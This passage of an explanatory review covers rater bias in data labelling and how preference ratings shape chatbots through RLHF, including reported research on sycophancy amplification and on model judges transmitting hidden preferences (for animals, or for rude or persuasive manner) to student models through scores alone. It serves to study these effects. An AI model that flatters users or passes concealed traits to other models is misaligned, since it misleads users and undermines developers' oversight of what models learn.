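A project can also use records of how raters worked. *Improving User Behavior Prediction* (Ng, Jaidka and colleagues, 2024) combined several classifiers and weighted their predictions by the time raters took per task, the number of tasks they had completed, their agreement with others and the length of the text. This outperformed standard combinations of classifiers by 14% on held-out data and 12% on another dataset. Such records may help with fatigue and haste, but they can miss anxiety, because an anxious rater can work carefully and at a normal speed.

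### Estimating bias by group

When people give only a few labels each, information about similar raters can help. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) examined Wikipedia comments labelled by people of different ages, genders, education levels and first languages. Native English speakers gave the label "toxic" 16.9% of the time, and non-native speakers 11.8%, on comments that both groups had labelled.

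Liu and colleagues' method, GroupAnno, estimates two rates for each rater: sensitivity, which is the chance of recognising a toxic comment, and specificity, which is the chance of recognising a harmless one. For each of these, it assumes that

rater's expected rate = overall average + effects of the rater's groups + individual remainder

The algorithm alternates between estimating the comments' true labels and improving its estimates of the classifier and the raters. A rater who has given few labels gets an estimate close to the average of similar raters instead of everyone's average. In two simulated datasets, where Liu and colleagues knew the true rates, GroupAnno's estimates of the eight group rates were all within 0.06 of them.

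The table gives the F1 scores, in percent, of classifiers trained with three methods. The middle method estimates each rater's error rates without using groups.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Individual error rates | GroupAnno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 51.3 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Personal attacks | 45.9 | 83.6 | 83.9 |
| Toxicity | 43.0 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| Meeting transcripts | 90.1 | 90.8 | 91.0 |

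GroupAnno beat the individual method by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, so knowing the groups added little here. Its large advantage over majority voting deserves caution. On toxicity, the classifier trained on majority votes was 79% accurate, but no group had called more than 17% of the comments toxic, so a program that always answered "not toxic" would probably have done better.

Researchers could apply the same idea to anxiety by comparing the more anxious half of raters with the calmer half. In Gruda and Hasan's data, each half would have about 1,500 ratings in total, enough to estimate its average severity far more precisely than any individual rater's. But if the anxious raters see more anxiety than the calm ones, the difference does not show whether the anxious raters are exaggerating it or the calm raters are missing it.

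### The bias that all raters share

All these methods learn about raters by comparing them with one another, so they cannot detect a tendency that everyone shares. For any number *b*,

item value + leaning = (item value + *b*) + (leaning − *b*)

Both sides of this equation predict exactly the same ratings, so no amount of data from these raters can show which is correct. Most models therefore rely on the assumption that the raters' average leaning is zero.

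When labels are categories, shared bias can make an algorithm assign a high probability to the wrong label. Suppose half of all tweets are anxious, and each rater labels 80% of anxious tweets and 20% of calm ones "anxious". An "anxious" vote then multiplies the odds that a tweet is anxious by 4, and a "calm" vote divides them by 4. If four of five raters misread a calm tweet because it mentions a boss, the odds become 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. More raters with the same reaction would raise it further, because the formula treats their votes as independent evidence although they have a common cause.

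Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that raters can agree reliably on a biased assessment. In *Rater effects*, an editorial on statistical models of ratings, Eckes (2017) distinguishes methods that compare raters with each other from those that compare them with an external criterion, such as scores that experts have agreed on. Only the second kind can reveal a shared bias. For example, if some items have true labels, a researcher can count each rater's errors on them directly. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) explains that the Dawid-Skene method approximates this count without true labels.

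The right standard depends on what the scores should measure. If they should measure how anxious the tweets' authors were, researchers can use the authors' self-reports, as suggested earlier, to estimate the leaning:

shared leaning on a subject = average of (label − self-report) on that subject − average of (label − self-report) on other subjects

Correcting labels against self-reports can require a lot of data. If the two typically differ by 0.8 points, detecting a leaning of 0.10 points with 80% probability requires about 1,000 tweets on the subject and 1,000 on others. Self-reports also contain errors. If anxious people exaggerate their anxiety and often write about their bosses, the correction would transfer their exaggeration to the scores.

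Experts can set a standard with less data if their scores are more precise, but they may also share a bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) applied many-facet Rasch analysis to language models as raters and found that their overall severity matched a human expert's. The match is weak evidence of whether the expert was too severe.

If the scores should measure how anxious a tweet seems to the public, the best standard is a representative sample of readers. They could rate a few hundred of the tweets, and researchers could use the differences between their ratings and the larger pool's to correct the pool's labels. A project that has measured its raters' anxiety and has an outside estimate of the population's average can also use γ from the mixed-effects model to predict the ratings a pool with that average would have given. This adjustment corrects only for anxiety, not for other differences between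 the raters and the public.

Researchers sometimes correct labels with a rule instead of a measured standard. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* adjusts combined labels so that different groups receive positive labels at similar rates. Applied to anxiety, such a rule could require tweets about bosses to be labeled anxious about as often as other tweets. This would remove the raters' shared bias, but also any real difference in how anxious people are when they write about their bosses.

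### Preventing rater effects

Some rater effects are easier to prevent than to correct, and a project can do this by recruiting raters who match the population whose judgment it wants to predict. Suppose volunteers are half a standard deviation more anxious than the public, as in the earlier example, and a project wants 604 raters, with equal numbers from each quarter of the public, ranked by anxiety. Only about 12% of volunteers would belong to the calmest quarter, so the project would have to screen about 1,260 volunteers to find the 151 it needs from that group.

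Weighting the ratings is cheaper. In the earlier jury example, giving anxious raters' scores a weight of 0.5 and everyone else's a weight of 1.5 produces the same result, 2.55. Weighting loses some precision, because the weighted pool of 604 raters provides only as much information about the average as 483 equally weighted raters. Both methods can match the pool only on traits the project has measured.

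Overlap between raters makes later corrections possible. Kennedy and colleagues used 23% of their ratings for the shared reference comments. Random assignment with several raters per item already creates overlap across the whole pool, so Gruda and Hasan would have gained little from reference tweets. Projects that work in batches or with separate teams need shared items much more. If the aim is to score people instead of single texts, more texts per person may help more than more ratings of each text. Eckes reports a simulation by Casabianca and Wolfe in which the number of tasks mattered most for the accuracy of people's scores, and the number of ratings per answer hardly mattered.

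Rater training holds raters to an outside standard while they work. According to the Center for Assessment, testing organisations commonly mix answers that experts have already scored into the answers being rated. They can retrain or dismiss a rater who departs too far from the experts, or have someone else rescore the answers. This can reduce a bias that all the raters share, provided the experts don't share it. But if the goal is to learn how ordinary readers see a tweet, training raters to agree with experts removes part of what the project is meant to measure.

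Clearer instructions involve a similar choice. The Center for Assessment gives an example in which raters first had to look for a "thorough and accurate explanation", and later only for the required concept and two supporting details. Such changes improved agreement by up to 30%. A project on anxiety could tell raters to give high scores only to tweets that mention worry or fear. Raters would probably agree more often, but they would have to score "At work feeling terrible" low, although Gruda and Hasan's raters gave it 3.4 out of 4.

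## Ratings that train language models

A model that scores tweets can only repeat its raters' shared leanings in its scores. When developers train a chatbot with ratings, the ratings change what it writes, and this extra step can enlarge a small leaning.

### From preference labels to a chatbot

To build a chatbot, developers often start by training a language model on example answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these preference labels to score any answer. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which had earlier been used to turn choices between video clips into scores. The difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second.

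Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. In the ideal case,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / penalty strength)

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this method alongside DPO, which trains the language model on the preference labels directly. It also states an assumption behind most reward models, that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. This assumption fails when the rater pool differs from the population.

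When a rater compares two answers, the rater's severity applies to both and cancels out, as it did with the clips. Stress can therefore affect preference labels only if its effect on the rater's judgment depends on the content of the answers.

### The strain hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an interaction of this kind in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the three-stage method above). They suggest that raters under lasting psychological strain come to prefer answers that immediately acknowledge a user's feelings, validate them unconditionally, mirror them, and spend a long time on them before suggesting what to do. They base this on research showing that people use their current feelings as evidence when making judgments, and that distress makes people seek closeness and safety.

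The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have described violent material, high daily volumes, low pay and little psychological support. People who compare chatbot answers may work for the same vendors and carry over strain from those tasks. The comparison work may also expose them to distressing prompts, such as ones about self-harm. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little public evidence about preference raters' working conditions, and they present no evidence that strain has changed anyone's preference labels.

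Their paper traces how such a change would reach a chatbot. Suppose a user writes about a recent death. One answer comforts the user at length, and the other comforts briefly, then suggests practical help. Rested raters choose each answer half the time. Strained raters, who supply a fraction *f* of the labels, choose the longer comfort with probability 1/2 + *d*.

1. The labels shift by *f* × *d*. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters and *d* is 0.15, the comforting answer wins with a probability of 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53.
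2. The reward model fits this probability by scoring the comforting answer log(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12 higher than the other. Without strain, the two scores would be equal.
3. Training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer against the other by e^(0.12 / penalty strength).

The table shows the result for several penalties. The last column assumes that the language model would otherwise give the two answers equally often.

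| Penalty strength | Odds multiplied by | Share of the comforting answer among the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

With a penalty strength of 1, the language model gives the comforting answer exactly as often as the raters chose it. Weaker penalties exaggerate the raters' preference, along with every other difference in score. If 60% of raters prefer an answer because it is more accurate, a penalty strength of 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 58. A shift of three percentage points therefore matters mostly when two answers are otherwise about equally good.

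Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose *f* and *d* only to illustrate the calculation, and say that the size of the effect in real systems has not been measured. The result depends heavily on both numbers. If strain added 1.5 percentage points instead of 15, the odds at a penalty strength of 0.1 would rise by a factor of 1.13 instead of 3.3.

The later steps have more support than the first. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed a different leaning, raters' preference for answers that agree with the user. To a first approximation, they found, training makes such answers more common if they score higher on average than the rest. For any trait that an answer either has or lacks, and for a small amount of training, this works out as

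change in the trait's share ≈ share × (1 − share) × average score gap / penalty strength

If 30% of a chatbot's answers to grieving users comfort at length, and these score 0.12 higher on average, training with a penalty strength of 1 raises their share by about 2.5 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that such score gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derived a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop agreement from increasing. A developer could use the same idea against excessive comforting, but would first have to know how much comfort is excessive.

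### Raters who share working conditions

The shift *f* × *d* survives averaging even if all raters work independently. If many of them work for the same vendor, with the same schedules and material, their labels may also resemble one another. Survey statisticians measure the cost of such clustering with the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced:

effective number of raters = number of raters / (1 + (cluster size − 1) × correlation within clusters)

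Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who give one label each and work in clusters of 200. If labels within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide as much information about the average preference as about 48 independent ones.

If raters split evenly on a question, the standard error of the winning share would rise from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, and an auditor could easily miss a shift of three points. Hiring more people at the same five workplaces would hardly help, because a workplace whose raters' answers have a correlation of 0.1 never counts for more than ten independent raters, however many it employs. Spreading the work over more vendors would help much more.

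Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that correlation does not change the expected shift. But a reward model learns from the labels it receives, which include whatever the five clusters happen to share. With few clusters, this chance error can be larger than the shift from strain.

Nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters, and 0.1 may be too high for most questions. On an evenly divided question, a correlation of 0.1 means that the share choosing a given option in a typical cluster differs from the overall share by 16 percentage points. A gap that large seems more plausible for questions on which vendors give different instructions than for an ordinary comparison of two answers.

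### Five predictions and a plan to test them

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive five predictions:

1. The longer raters work with distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers.
2. The comforting style is strongest in chatbots' answers about trauma or loneliness, and weakest in answers to neutral questions.
3. Chatbots trained by different rater populations under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
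4. Chatbots trained by strained raters validate more and redirect less when a user is in distress.
5. On prompts at the border between emotional support and a safety refusal, these chatbots lean towards support.

The first prediction is the most direct, but only AI companies and their vendors have the records needed to test it. The others concern finished chatbots, so outsiders can look for the predicted pattern. Finding it would be weak evidence of strain, however, because a developer may deliberately make a chatbot comfort grieving users more than users who ask about train times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list intentional design among the alternative explanations.

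Their audit plan uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Each chatbot answers every prompt at least five times. Programs then count validating phrases and hedges, find where the first validating sentence comes, and calculate

(validating sentences + 1) / (redirecting sentences + 1)

Where possible, the auditors also compare the answers with what people wrote in support forums.

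The proposed pilot compares three versions of Tülu 3, an open language model: one trained on example answers, one after DPO, and one after a last stage that rewards answers a program can check. The pilot succeeds if the increase in comforting style on distressing prompts differs between versions by more than 0.3 standard deviations. It can show whether the measurements work, but it can't test the strain hypothesis, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the newly generated answers in Tülu's DPO data. Any leaning in those ratings therefore came from a model judge.

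A controlled experiment would be more informative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. If stress changed preferences by 15 percentage points, an experiment with about 170 people in each group, each judging one pair of answers, would have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a three-point change, it would need more than 4,000 people per group. The experiment would need ethical review because it exposes people to stress.

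### Rater effects in existing data

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured other rater effects in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Raj used shrinkage to estimate how severe each of 1,394 raters was (the offset) and how widely each spread their scores (the slope).

Correcting a reward model's predictions for these two habits reduced their typical error on new scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. But the model predicted the preferred answer in 68.3% of pairs with or without the correction, because adding a constant to the scores or stretching their scale can't change which answer scores higher.

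Raters' recorded characteristics explain little of these habits. Raj tested six, including age, education and politics. Only the effect of gender remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

Psychological traits did not predict ratings much better in *PluriHarms*. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the same 150 chatbot prompts for harmfulness, also from 0 to 100, and recorded the raters' demographics, values, moral concerns, empathy and imagination. Together, these traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits.

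Even these figures may be too high. The analysis has no separate constant for each rater, so it treats ratings from the same person as independent evidence. Ten traits chosen at random would explain about a tenth of the variance in 100 people's average ratings. If that variance is a fifth of the total, chance alone would explain 2% of the total. Li and colleagues also found small interactions between traits and certain kinds of harm, but did not measure trait anxiety or neuroticism.

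Ratings also vary within the same person. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM where someone had rated nearly the same prompt and answer twice. In 136 of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the answer "Hi there! How can I help you today?" after the prompt "Hello". Mood could be one reason, but so could carelessness or having no real opinion about a greeting.

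In the *PluriHarms* data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters also gave milder ratings, so their inconsistency would not average out as purely random changes would. The more and less consistent halves of the raters differed by 13 points on average, and inconsistency correlated at −.65 with the average harm rating. When the researchers drew panels of five raters, leaving out the less consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

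This finding depends on how Li and colleagues define inconsistency. They compare how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much that person's ratings vary across random sets of prompts. But they deliberately wrote prompts of different severity, so someone who separates mild from serious prompts within a theme can look inconsistent. Someone who rates everything about child harm close to 100 looks consistent and also has a high average. The definition may therefore produce part of the correlation. Demographic and psychological traits did not predict inconsistency, so a project could not screen for it by asking raters about those traits.

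Evidence of change over time is thinner. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled texts in successive batches. Their runs of identical labels lengthened from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, mainly because of two of the raters. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where the runs lengthened. This suggests growing fatigue or boredom, but nobody measured the raters' strain, and the labels recorded sentiment, not preferences between answers.

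One study, *Personality Matters* (2025), links personality to people's choice of chatbot. Participants worked with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and the researchers sorted them by the Keirsey types, an alternative to the Big Five. The types differed in how helpful they found each chatbot. "Rationals" judged by precision and whether the chatbot completed the task, while "Idealists" paid more attention to whether it understood them. If a vendor's raters were mostly of one type, a reward model could learn that type's preferences, though the study did not train a model to test this.

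Published preference data are often too sparse for anyone to look for such groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. In the earlier example, if an answer wins 53% of the time, every rater may have a 53% chance of choosing it, or a fifth of the raters may have a 65% chance and the rest a 50% chance. With one label per rater, both cases produce the same data. Rater identifiers, times and working conditions would help distinguish the two cases. Testing the reward model on new raters would not reveal the strain if those raters worked under the same conditions.

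### A model as the only rater

Developers increasingly have a language model compare or score the answers, because it is faster and cheaper than using people. If one model scores everything, its scores can't be averaged with those of other raters, and answers can't be assigned to raters at random. Asking the same model several times reduces momentary error but doesn't change its leanings.

Model judges share some of people's leanings. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents a toolkit for measuring which traits raters reward, such as brevity or structured formatting. In one set of preference labels, experts, other people and model judges rewarded similar traits. Experts favoured these traits least strongly and model judges most strongly, possibly because the models follow simpler rules. Training a chatbot on the model judges' labels would therefore push it harder towards the same style.

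A judge's scores can also carry a preference unrelated to the texts. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Kim and Choi trained small language models, called students, to write lists of invented syllables or numbers that could not contain an animal's name. A judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and training made the higher-scoring lists more likely. Kim and Choi had given the judge a preference for one animal, through either an instruction or earlier training. They trained a second copy of the student with a judge that preferred another animal, then compared how probable the two animals' names were in the copies' answers about their favourite animal.

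Kim and Choi tested 48 settings, which combined two students, two ways of giving the judge a preference for an animal, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two settings because the students broke the rules for the lists too often. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal, at a false-discovery rate of 5%, so about one of the 17 results is likely to be a false alarm. In two of the settings, the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' scores and the transfer disappeared, so the scores must have transmitted the preference.

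The effects were small. Typically, the relative probability of the two names differed between the copies by a factor of about 1.07. If one copy were equally likely to name either animal, the other would name its judge's animal about 52% of the time. When the researchers sampled answers in 12 settings, the students' chosen animals changed in only two, and chance could explain these changes.

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After training, the student's description of its own manner had changed in six of 12 settings, but in two of those six it moved away from the judge's preference. The choices implied by the students' answer probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point. A judge's preference is therefore not enough to predict what a student will learn. Kim and Choi recommend testing a judge's scores on the student's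 own outputs before training, because this identified some settings where no transfer occurred.

Earlier in 2026, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that a judge's trait can pass to another model even through labels that record only which output the judge preferred.

### How far the comparison with people goes

These experiments support one part of the argument about human raters, that the pattern of scores alone can pass a rater's leaning to a model, even if the model reads nothing the rater wrote. Human raters' shared reaction to tweets about bosses would reach a model in the same way.

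In Kim and Choi's main experiment, the judge was a copy of the student's original model with a liking added. With judges from the other model family, they detected no transfer in any setting. They also found none with larger judges of eight billion parameters, even when judge and student came from the same family. These judges' likings still affected their scores, but on different lists. A score pattern that moved one model towards liking elephants had little connection to elephants in another.

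Transfer through meaningless text thus seems to depend on similarity between judge and student, and a person has no such similarity to a language model. The experiments give no reason to expect that an anxious person's ratings of random syllables would make a model more anxious. People's leanings would have to pass through content that a model can recognise, such as a worried tone or a comforting phrase. Model judges can also pass on leanings this way, even when they are not similar to the student. A judge from another model family might not pass on a liking for elephants through numbers, but it could still teach a chatbot to write long answers by scoring them higher.

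### Panels of different judges

One possible remedy is to use several model judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine judges from seven model families vote on four tasks. In two tasks, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they picked the better of two explanations, and in the fourth, the better of two chatbot answers. For the first three tasks, the majority of 100 human labels counted as the correct answer.

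Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors correlated and applied Kish's formula again. On the first task, the average correlation was .391, so the number of independent votes was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The table gives accuracy in percent. The fourth column is Kohli's estimate for nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors.

| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Independent judges | Effective votes |
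|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 | 2.2 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 2.4 |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 2.5 |
| Chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 2.0 |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every task, although a project needs correct labels to know which judge is best. Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges, but Kohli explains that they compared the panels with average judges, not the best one. Weighting the judges by their estimated accuracy, or using the Dawid-Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

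Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Errors were only slightly more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families, and the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. On the first task, the judges were wrong in 9% of the cases where all nine agreed.

Even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Errors on these items are less likely to be defensible readings of unclear sentences. People's labels were more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the task.

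A second study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), found somewhat more independence among ten models that judged 1,133 pairs of chatbot answers. Their errors correlated at .206, so the ten together were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families, instructions or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

Panels may do better against a preference that only one judge has. If the nine judges' scores count equally, that preference affects the average by only a ninth of its original size. Kim and Choi's results suggest that even the same preference affects different models' scores on different texts, so much of it might average out. But neither they nor Kohli trained a student model on a panel's scores. Averaging would also leave any preference for long or heavily formatted answers that the judges share. Adding a tenth similar model to Kohli's panel would raise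 its value on the first task by only 0.03 votes. Human raters might add more because their errors are less alike, but Kohli leaves mixed panels of people and models as an open question.
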